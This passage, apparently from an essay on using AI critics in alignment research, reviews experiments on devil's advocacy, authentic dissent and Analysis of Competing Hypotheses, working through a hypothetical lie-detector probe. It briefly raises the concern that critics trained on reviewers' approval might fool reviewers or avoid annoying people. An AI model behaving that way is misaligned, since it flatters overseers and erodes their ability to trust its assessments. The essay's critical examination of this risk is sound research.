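The most obvious reply is that human researchers also seek the approval of reviewers, share assumptions and overlook the same things. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that the problem is likely to be worse with AI. They give plausible reasons, especially the one about optimisation pressure, but do not measure how much worse it would be.

The problem might also be smaller if developers trained models to imitate good alignment research instead of rewarding them for winning reviewers' approval. A commenter in the 2022 thread argued that a model trained this way would have no more incentive to fool reviewers than people have now. But a critic trained by imitation would still share human blind spots.

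Supporters can also reply that a critic only has to improve on current review. A team with two tired reviewers and a deadline doesn't need a critic that finds every flaw. This is a good reason to use critics, but review can improve overall while getting worse at catching some kinds of flaws.

Suppose 100 proposals each have one fatal flaw. Eighty of the flaws are familiar, and 20 are of a kind that reviewers tend to overlook. Without an AI critic, the reviewers catch 40 of the familiar flaws and 5 of the unfamiliar ones. With a critic, they catch 70 of the familiar flaws but none of the unfamiliar ones, because they trust the critic and read less closely. The total caught rises from 45 to 70, but the number of unfamiliar flaws that get through also rises, from 15 to 20. If the team also won't discover those flaws through later experience, it may be worse off with the critic.

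Reviewers could avoid some of this loss by writing down their own objections before they see the critic's. They should also treat a critic's objections differently from its approval. They can check whether an objection is right, but when a critic finds nothing wrong, they have nothing to check. Using critics to find problems is therefore easier to justify than using them to declare proposals sound.

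Bowkis and colleagues want better ways to train and test agents, and do not conclude that developers should stop using them. One suggestion is to give non-experts AI help with problems that experts can already judge. Another is to have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them with AI help. This second exercise is close to the contest that would test Leike's weak claim, so both sides could learn from much the same experiment.

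### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is about how much critics can help, and it turns on several narrower questions:

- **Does an objection help if the objector doesn't believe it?** An AI critic usually objects because someone told it to. Groups of people have long given one member the same job, and their experience may show whether such objections improve decisions or whether people learn to ignore them.
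- **Does a set method of reasoning make judgements more accurate?** A critic could compare the evidence with several rival explanations instead of arguing against one. This might correct a bias or merely make a bad judgement look careful.
- **Can training teach a critic to find flaws that its trainers would miss?** If it can't, optimisation pressure will limit what critics can add.
- **Can critics tell a sound experiment from a flawed one?** They would have to do this before anyone has results, and when both proposals are well written.
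- **Can critics tell which objections are fatal, and which proposals are worth the money?** A critic could find every flaw in the lie-detector proposal and still give the most attention to the number of training runs.
- **Do people make better decisions after reading critiques?** They might catch more bad proposals, but they might also believe false objections or stop reading carefully themselves.
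- **Can several critics make up for the faults of one?** Supporters hope that different critics will catch different flaws. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about shared errors suggests that they may all miss the same ones.

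## Does assigning someone to object improve decisions?

People were assigning someone to object long before they built AI critics. In 1587 the Catholic Church created an office, popularly known as the devil's advocate, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were frauds. Managers and intelligence agencies later borrowed the idea, and researchers have run experiments on it since the 1970s.

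Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against a plan, whatever that person believes. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. Researchers have asked whether devil's advocacy is better than having no objector, and whether it works as well as authentic dissent. Their answers depend a good deal on how they measured success, and many never checked whether the decision was right.

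### Two procedures for arguing

Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, describe how a group typically uses devil's advocacy. The group splits in two. One half works out its assumptions and a strategy without the other half, which then looks for faults. The first half revises the strategy wherever it accepts the criticism. They repeat this until both halves accept the result.

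In dialectical inquiry, the second half of the group must also produce a plan, based on assumptions opposed to those of the first half. The two halves debate, and then the whole group agrees on one set of assumptions and one strategy.

A devil's advocate reading the lie-detector proposal might point out that the model lied in the test only when the team instructed it to. In dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume from the start that instructed lies differ from spontaneous ones and design a study on that basis, perhaps using lies that models had told unprompted. The first team would then have both a reason to doubt its own study and an alternative to it. Dialectical inquiry takes much more work and may cause more ill feeling. Supporters of devil's advocacy argue that people who have only written a criticism are less attached to it than people who have built a rival plan.

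An AI critic that lists flaws acts as a devil's advocate. People could just as easily ask it for a rival proposal, but they would then have two proposals to check.

### What the management experiments measured

Most of the early experiments were about business strategy. Researchers compared the two procedures with each other, with groups that simply worked towards a consensus, and with an "expert" approach in which people received a single, unchallenged recommendation.

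By the 1980s, researchers disagreed about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was better. Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the question in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* by statistically combining the results of separate studies, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), his second meta-analysis, published in 1990, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

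Different experiments defined "better" decisions differently. Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that much of the research comparing the two procedures used a single type of exercise, in which people repeatedly predict a number from several indicators and learn how much weight to give each one. This exercise measures accuracy, because the experimenter knows the right number, but it is very different from deciding whether an experiment would support its conclusion. Schweiger and Finger also found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and they doubted that earlier experiments had implemented either procedure properly.

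Other experiments gave groups a business problem with no single right answer and had people rate the quality of the groups' assumptions and recommendations. In the studies that Tung and Quaddus review, groups using either procedure usually scored higher than consensus groups on at least one of these ratings, but not always the same one. One study found more valid assumptions, while another found better recommendations but no difference in assumptions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared the two procedures in 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer.

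*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published over fifty years. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and had no leaders, whereas the case studies involved working managers and their bosses, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

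The type of task may matter more than the choice of procedure. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 experiment by Murrell and colleagues in which high-conflict methods such as devil's advocacy helped on tasks where a group succeeds if any one member finds the answer, but hurt on tasks where everyone's contributions add up. Finding a fatal flaw is the first kind of task, because only one person needs to notice the instructed lies, provided the others then recognise the problem. Writing a proposal is more like the second. If the finding holds for research, a team should write a draft before bringing in the devil's advocate.

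### The same words from someone who means them

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that devil's advocacy can replace authentic dissent. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the earlier study, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and every participant favoured a sum below $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, the script had one member argue for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this was her real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

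Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the position they already held.

Perhaps they had assumed that the devil's advocate didn't believe what she was arguing. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by having groups of four discuss a management problem for eight rounds. One member of each group worked for the experimenters and typed the same script every time. When she played devil's advocate, some groups knew that she agreed with her script, some knew that she disagreed, and some didn't know what she thought. In the remaining groups, she wasn't assigned the role and gave the same arguments as her own opinion.

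The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only authentic dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when everyone knew she believed what she argued.

It can be reasonable to give an assigned objection less weight. Suppose a quarter of proposals have a fatal flaw, and a colleague who is free to say what she thinks objects to 60 per cent of the flawed proposals and 10 per cent of the sound ones.

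Chance of a fatal flaw if she objects = (0.25 × 0.6) ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 67 per cent

A devil's advocate objects to every proposal, so knowing that she objected leaves the chance at 25 per cent. Her readers can learn only from the content of her objection.

This does not fully explain Nemeth's results. A devil's advocate who everyone knows believes her own argument provides the same evidence of real disagreement as an authentic dissenter, yet she had no effect. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone differently once they know she is playing a part, because they cannot hope to change her mind, and adds that role-playing lacks the courage and conviction of real dissent.

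Neither experiment measured accuracy. The injury case had no correct sum, and a longer list of solutions does not guarantee a better choice. A team with a sound proposal might be worse off if an objection made it see both sides as equally strong. The scripts also prevented any real argument, whereas people in a lab meeting first respond to an objection by questioning the person who made it.

### When members of the group already disagree

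Two experiments in Germany studied disagreement that existed before the discussion began. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy.

The experimenters measured whether each group looked mainly for information that supported the option it favoured. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this one-sided search. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which suggests that real disagreement works partly by making people less sure of themselves.

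*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines the tendency to keep investing in something that is failing. Groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. The groups were less likely to persist with a losing option when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

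Assigned objections may therefore add something to real disagreement even if they cannot replace it. One possible reason is that a devil's advocate supports a person who already has doubts. If so, an AI critic might be most useful to a team where someone is privately uneasy about the plan.

These experiments did not measure accuracy either. A group that searches for information evenly can still choose badly, and giving up on a losing investment is sometimes a mistake. Nemeth's experiments and the two German ones are the main direct comparisons of assigned and authentic dissent, and none shows which leads to correct decisions more often.

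### Groups with a right answer to find

To measure accuracy, researchers need a decision with a right answer that the group could miss. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a "hidden profile", in which the members together have all the information they need but no member has enough to see the answer alone.

Students in groups of three chose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones. The other three candidates each had four good points and six bad ones. The experimenters gave every student all four good points about each weaker candidate, but divided the six bad points so that each student saw only two. For C, they gave every student all three bad points, but divided the seven good points so that each student saw only three.

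Each student chose a favourite individually, and the experimenters then used those choices to form the groups. The disagreement was real, since nobody had been asked to pretend to disagree.

| Group before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one person favoured the best | 42 | 62% |
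| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and they mentioned 71 per cent of the available information instead of 54. The members of one group that agreed named their favourite and chose him without exchanging any information.

A mistaken critic might therefore still be useful, if answering it makes the team look again at facts it had neglected. But nearly three-quarters of the groups in which everyone was wrong in different ways still chose badly. Their advantage over the groups that agreed was only just statistically significant, and an earlier experiment by other researchers had found no such advantage. The groups' members also already had the missing facts between them. If nobody on the lie-detector team knows how detectors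 perform on spontaneous lies, the team can't find out by arguing for longer.

A member who favoured the best candidate, C, made a much bigger difference, although these members had no better information than anyone else. They kept the group talking about C until C's other good points came out. This result also calls for some caution, because the experimenters could not randomly assign who would favour C.

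Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups using devil's advocacy on the same kind of problem made better decisions than groups that discussed it freely. This is some of the best evidence for assigned objection, because one option was in fact better than the others. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is harder to uncover. Their study did not include authentic dissenters, so its result doesn't contradict Nemeth's.

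Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that devil's advocacy also gives a discussion more structure, and the structure might explain results like this one. A team might do just as well by spending twenty minutes listing the ways its experiment could mislead it, with nobody assigned to object.

### What it costs to object

Waddell and colleagues also found that the groups with a devil's advocate in their experiment had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the method only for teams already used to constructive criticism. De Dreu and Weingart likewise conclude that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies.

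In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, an earlier experiment by Fjermestad, groups discussed strategy online using either dialectical inquiry or a consensus approach. The dialectical inquiry groups felt they had examined the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no better. The consensus groups were more willing to accept their decision and to work together again.

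A researcher who sees a fatal flaw in a colleague's proposal has reasons to keep quiet. The objection may save the team a month of work, but it will probably annoy the author, who will get most of the credit if the revised study succeeds. Reviewing a proposal carefully also takes time from the researcher's own work.

The experiments on authentic dissent don't measure how often people voice their doubts, because a scripted dissenter always speaks up. Devil's advocacy could therefore be the better policy even if it is less persuasive. Suppose authentic dissent changes a team's mind about a flawed proposal 60 per cent of the time, and an assigned objection does so 30 per cent of the time. If people with real doubts voice them in three meetings out of ten, authentic dissent would stop 18 per cent of the flawed proposals, while a devil's advocate who speaks at every meeting would stop 30 per cent.

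Someone assigned to object will always find something to say, and may exaggerate a small weakness to justify the role. Paying for each accepted objection would give critics a reason to look harder, but also to insist that a missing training run is fatal to a proposal.

A language model has no friendships to risk by objecting, and it loses nothing by spending an hour on someone else's idea. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) proposes AI agents as assigned objectors, partly because people find the role hard to sustain and struggle to argue persuasively for things they don't believe. But a model trained on people's approval may also have learned to avoid annoying them.

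### Permanent offices for objecting

Some institutions have tried to make objection somebody's permanent job. In October 1973, American intelligence agencies gave no clear warning before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Two days before the attack, a joint report had called major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023), William Colby, the director of central intelligence, afterward told Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed some automatic way of challenging the consensus.

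His staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974. General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, suggested adding a dissent, clearly labeled as artificial, to estimates that passed unanimously every year. The staff then interviewed current and former senior officials about a permanent arrangement, and most opposed it.

Many of the officials thought analysts and their managers should question one another's judgements at every stage, without a separate body. Some said a devil's advocate tends to take increasingly extreme positions because everybody knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that nobody had grounds to accept. Others would allow a devil's advocate where a mistake could have very serious consequences. The staff also noticed that managers were happiest with the versions least likely to make any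 difference. The agencies never carried out the plan, though Marchio thinks the attempt influenced later ones, such as the CIA's Red Cell, created after the attacks of September 2001.

After 1973, Israel set up a small review department in military intelligence to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israeli intelligence still failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 2023. That failure does not prove the department useless, because it may have prevented other mistakes that nobody heard about, or commanders may have ignored it when it was right.

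The CIA's "Team B" exercise of 1976 was closer to authentic dissent. A group of outside experts assessed the Soviet Union's forces and intentions separately from the agency's analysts. Many of the outsiders already took a darker view of Soviet intentions, and their report was more alarming than the agency's. Critics later argued that the report had greatly exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes. If the critics were right, sincere and well-informed dissenters moved the debate in the wrong direction.

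The Catholic Church has used both kinds of objector. It abolished the traditional role of devil's advocate in 1983. But when it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to argue against her. It decided that his objections were irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, but nobody can know what it would have done without him.

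Cases like these show how an office for objection can fail. Managers can weaken or ignore it, and its staff can lose credibility by objecting to everything. The cases cannot show whether such offices make decisions more accurate. Judging an office would require a record of all its objections and how each one turned out, including the false alarms.

Few organisations seem to have checked whether assigning someone to object improves their decisions. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that formal methods of analysis, including devil's advocacy, had received little systematic evaluation. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) reviewed a sample of published research and found moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works, and that conflict tends to improve the quality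 of analysis. But Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and a third of them never used formal methods.

### What a model told to object can offer

The evidence suggests that an objection is most likely to help when it gives people information they had not considered. A critic reading the lie-detector proposal has only what the team wrote down, so it can't raise a failed pilot study that nobody mentioned. But it may cite published work the team has missed, such as Hollinsworth and colleagues' finding that detectors do far worse on unprompted lies. The team can check that finding itself, so it matters much less whether the critic believes its own objection.

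The wording of the instruction can limit what an assigned critic says. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) prompts a model to play devil's advocate about a group's favourite job applicant in at most 75 words. The model must stick to facts and must not suggest which of an applicant's qualities matter more. Under those instructions, a critic of a research proposal could remind a team that all the lies in its study were told on instruction, but it could not say that this flaw was fatal to the proposal.

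An objector should also form its view independently of the people it advises. A model has no loyalty to the team, which helps, but it isn't independent if it also wrote the proposal. And if it is told to object to every proposal, the fact that it objected is no evidence that the proposal is flawed.

The team could avoid this last problem by first asking the model whether the study should go ahead, without hinting at the answer, and then asking for the strongest objections. If the model rejects bad proposals more often than good ones, its verdict is evidence, just as a colleague's would be. This holds even if the model has no beliefs or courage, as long as it could have approved the proposal.

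An objector's effort may matter as well. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that writes a case against each of its own decisions to buy a stock. Someone spends several days on the case and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without requiring anyone to disagree with the purchase. She offers no evidence that it improves the firm's returns, but a team could copy the method by making a critic defend its objections under questioning before anyone accepts or dismisses them.

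Finally, the people who hear the objection must still be able to change their plans. An AI critic can read a draft within minutes, before the team has spent money on the experiment or promised results to a funder. If the team asks for criticism only after it has won the grant, even a correct objection may come too late. The team can also ignore a model more easily than a colleague who will be at the next meeting.

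### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether telling a critic to object matters, using perhaps 30 proposals with a fatal flaw that later work confirmed and 30 that turned out to be sound. A model would criticise each proposal twice, once instructed to object and once free to approve. The researchers would keep the cases in which both versions made almost the same objection, including some false objections to sound proposals.

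Alignment researchers who did not know how the proposals had turned out would then decide which to fund. One group would read an objection knowing that the model had been free to approve the proposal. A second would read the same objection knowing that the model had been told to object. A third would receive it from a human colleague who believed it. A fourth would reread the proposal for the same amount of time without seeing an objection, to test whether a second look is enough to improve decisions.

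Researchers should count mistakes on flawed and sound proposals separately. Suppose people who reread only the proposals reject 9 of the 30 flawed ones and 3 of the 30 sound ones, while people who also read assigned objections reject 18 flawed and 12 sound. The objections led readers to reject nine more proposals of each kind, so they made readers more suspicious overall but no better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones.

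If Nemeth's findings extend to accuracy, people should catch more of the flawed proposals when they know the critic was free to approve than when they know it was told to object. If only the content of the objection matters, they should do equally well in both cases, and a team could just tell its critic to object.

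## Does comparing rival hypotheses improve accuracy?

A devil's advocate argues against one conclusion. Another way to challenge a conclusion is to list the other explanations that might be true and ask which the evidence contradicts least. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out a procedure for this, usually called ACH, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book.

After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, a 2004 American law required analysts to use structured techniques, and ACH became one of the best known. In a 2009 handbook, the US government called ACH highly effective. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that the government cited no evidence for this.

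An AI critic could follow Heuer's steps too, and fill in a large matrix much faster than a person. But the experiments on people give little reason to think that the whole procedure makes judgements more accurate. Some of its parts look more useful, especially for criticising research proposals.

### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer thought that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. Often a great deal of evidence does, but the same evidence may support other answers just as well. His procedure tries to prevent this mistake:

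1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
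4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the fewest contradictions is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that seem unlikely.
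8. Say in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps distinguish between rival hypotheses. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but it has little diagnostic value for identifying the illness, because many illnesses cause fever.

### A matrix for the lie detector

Suppose the lie-detector team has run its study and some follow-up tests. The probe did well, and the team wants to know what it has learned to recognise. The results in the matrix below are invented. A plus means the result is consistent with the explanation, and a minus means the result contradicts it.

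| Result | The probe recognises lying | It recognises the instruction to lie | It recognises false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| It classifies 95% of the test answers correctly | + | + | + |
| Five training runs give similar scores | + | + | + |
| It does not flag honest mistakes | + | + | − |
| It misses outright lies told without instruction | − | + | − |
| **Contradictions** | **1** | **0** | **2** |

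The high score and the repeated training runs are consistent with all three explanations, so the team would remove both results in step 4. The other two results favour the explanation that the probe recognises the instruction.

In step 6, the team would ask what happens if one of those results is wrong. For example, the lies told without instruction may not have been lies, since Smith and colleagues warn that it is hard to establish whether a statement is a lie. Without that row, no result would contradict either "lying" or "the instruction to lie", so the team could not choose between them.

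### Where counting contradictions goes wrong

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. It uses the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence and how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Counting contradictions leaves out the starting probabilities and much of the information about the evidence.

Suppose hypothesis 1 starts with a probability of 90 per cent and hypothesis 2 with 10 per cent. Two independent findings then come in, each twice as likely under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1.

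Starting odds = 90 to 10 = 9 to 1

Odds after both findings = (9 × ½ × ½) to 1 = 9 to 4

Probability of hypothesis 1 = 9 ÷ (9 + 4) ≈ 69 per cent

An analyst using ACH might mark both findings as inconsistent with hypothesis 1 and consistent with hypothesis 2. Hypothesis 2 would then rank higher in the matrix because it has no contradictions and hypothesis 1 has two, even though hypothesis 2 has only a 31 per cent chance of being true. It would take four such findings to make hypothesis 2 more likely than hypothesis 1.

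Heuer anticipated part of this problem. He let analysts write a probability in each cell instead of a plus or minus, and list their prior assumptions as evidence. He also insisted that analysts make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix. But he gave no rule for combining any of this with the contradictions.

The count also ignores supporting evidence. In a common version of the method, analysts rate each piece of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Mandel and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH adds up only the negative ratings, so it prefers B, even though hardly any evidence supports it.

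They suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. But most intelligence questions concern particular events, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single finding rarely settles them. The same is true of many alignment questions. For example, a probe that misses one lie might still be a fairly good lie detector.

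Small differences in how strictly analysts rate evidence can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five findings count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. They all give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, so A wins. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases and gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, so B wins.

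### Tests of the method

In a 1999 experiment by Folker, ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) then tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment was published in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

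The experimenters asked 24 employees of a research company what had caused an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The possible causes were that a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that the gun captain planted a device. Half the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Everyone read 60 pieces of evidence over four rounds. The experimenters ordered the evidence so that friction looked weak at first but had the least evidence against it by the end.

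Participants gave more weight to evidence that supported what they currently believed. ACH reduced this bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis, partly because the experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with. Half the participants were experienced, so each comparison involved only about a dozen people. The experiment could not measure accuracy because nobody knows what caused the explosion.

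Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on a problem with a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four invented tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had.

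If the clues are independent of one another, Bayes' theorem gives these answers:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability that the man belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, and the other group's by 21. The difference could have been due to chance. Both groups did worse than someone who ignored all the information and gave each tribe 25 per cent, which would have been off by only 13.5 points. ACH also did not help analysts rank the tribes correctly.

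Mandel and colleagues found, however, that analysts in the ACH group were better at judging how useful each clue was for identifying the tribe. The correlation between their ratings and the clues' actual usefulness was 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the other group (1 would be a perfect match). But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the clues better were hardly any more accurate about the tribes, while in the other group better ratings did go with better estimates. Mandel and colleagues did not expect this and recommend repeating the experiment. They speculate that ACH draws attention to each piece of evidence but gives analysts a poor way to combine the evidence.

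Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts:

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which clues were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
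| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was more thorough in several ways but mostly ignored the population shares, which the method does not cover. On this problem, an analyst who used the 12 clues perfectly but ignored the shares would give Acanda a 36 per cent chance and Conda 33 per cent, and so would choose Acanda, the least likely of the four tribes.

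The experiment tested what analysts do after half a day's training in ACH, and most did not follow the method as Heuer prescribed it. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on contradictory evidence, as the method requires, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Counting both sides is arguably more sensible than Heuer's rule, but it makes the results weaker evidence about the rule itself.

Precise percentages are also rare in intelligence work, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested 227 Canadian graduates with vaguer evidence. Participants judged whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Their evidence was a background check that rated one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants of varying reliability.

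These cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people's judgements were consistent. For example, they presented some cases twice with the roles of gang member and street artist reversed. People's probabilities differed between the two versions by an average of 22 percentage points if they used ACH and 18 if they didn't, and the gap between these averages was borderline statistically significant. ACH did not bring people's answers closer to what Bayes' theorem implied from their own reading of the evidence.

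Karvetski and Mandel summarise two other experiments. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. In a 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Developers would make the same mistake if they treated ten safety studies that share an assumption as ten separate pieces of evidence.

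### Is confirmation bias the problem?

ACH can reduce confirmation bias only in people who have it. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose which questions to ask. Students who had learned ACH preferred questions that might clear the suspect, but so did students who had received only general information about bias. The ACH group also failed to apply the method properly.

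*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) contains two studies. In one, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets compared pairs of hypotheses. About two-thirds balanced the evidence for and against, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone.

The other study tested the layout of the matrix on 161 staff and students at a British university. Everyone received the same information about two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. Of those who saw Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses across the top, 62 per cent chose the answer that suggested they had relied only on supporting evidence, as did 67 per cent of those who read the information as ordinary text. With the matrix turned on its side, so that each hypothesis had its own row, the figure was 39 per cent.

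Perhaps people find it easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right. The study tests only part of ACH, and the finding needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a critique's format might affect how well people use it. A team could easily try both layouts.

### Two corrections that did help

In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues found that simple arithmetic improved the estimates much more than ACH did. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. They averaged a total of 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other group.

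Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's estimates with the closest set that added up to 100. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 30, 40, 50 and 40 per cent. The total is 160, which is 60 too high, so the correction subtracts 15 points from each estimate.

Corrected estimates = 15, 25, 35 and 25 per cent

The probabilities from Bayes' theorem were 8, 15, 46 and 31, so this analyst's average error falls from 15 points to 8.5. For the real analysts, the correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. An even simpler method, dividing each estimate by the total, reduced it to 13.

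The other correction was to average several analysts' estimates. Suppose a second analyst's corrected estimates are 5, 15, 35 and 45 per cent, with an average error of 7 points.

Average of the two analysts = 10, 20, 35 and 35 per cent

This average has an error of 5.5 points, less than either analyst's own. One analyst put Dengo too low and the other too high, so these errors largely cancelled out. Both put Conda at 35 per cent instead of 46, so averaging left that error unchanged.

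With both corrections, the error of all 50 analysts together was 9 points, 61 per cent less than the original 23. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

These figures overstate how much the analysts knew. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it moved the estimates towards 25 per cent for each tribe, and 25 per cent was more accurate than most analysts' estimates. But averaging also improved the analysts' rankings of the tribes, while it did not improve rankings based on random numbers. This suggests the analysts had some real information, which was easier to see once their individual errors had cancelled out.

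A team could use the first correction on a single critic by asking it for the probability of each explanation of a result and adjusting the answers if they don't add up to 100 per cent. This works only if the explanations don't overlap and one of them must be true, so the list should include "something else". The correction cannot supply an explanation that the critic has missed.

### Does the method have other benefits?

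Supporters of ACH can reply that these experiments don't test what it is for. Heuer never promised that it would produce the right answer. He thought it would make analysts consider more possibilities and leave a record of how they reached their conclusion, so that other people could see where they disagree.

The written work from the tribe experiment tests the audit trail. In the ACH group, 9 of the 25 analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence. Among the 16 untrained analysts whose work Dhami and colleagues could check, every conclusion matched the reasoning before it. Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts also left a usable record by drawing a matrix without being told to.

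A matrix that doesn't match the conclusion can still be useful if someone notices the mismatch and asks about it. Heuer told analysts who disagreed with their matrix to go back and add whatever was missing. But a reader who sees only the matrix may wrongly believe it explains the decision. An AI critic could mislead readers in this way if it filled in the matrix after settling on a verdict.

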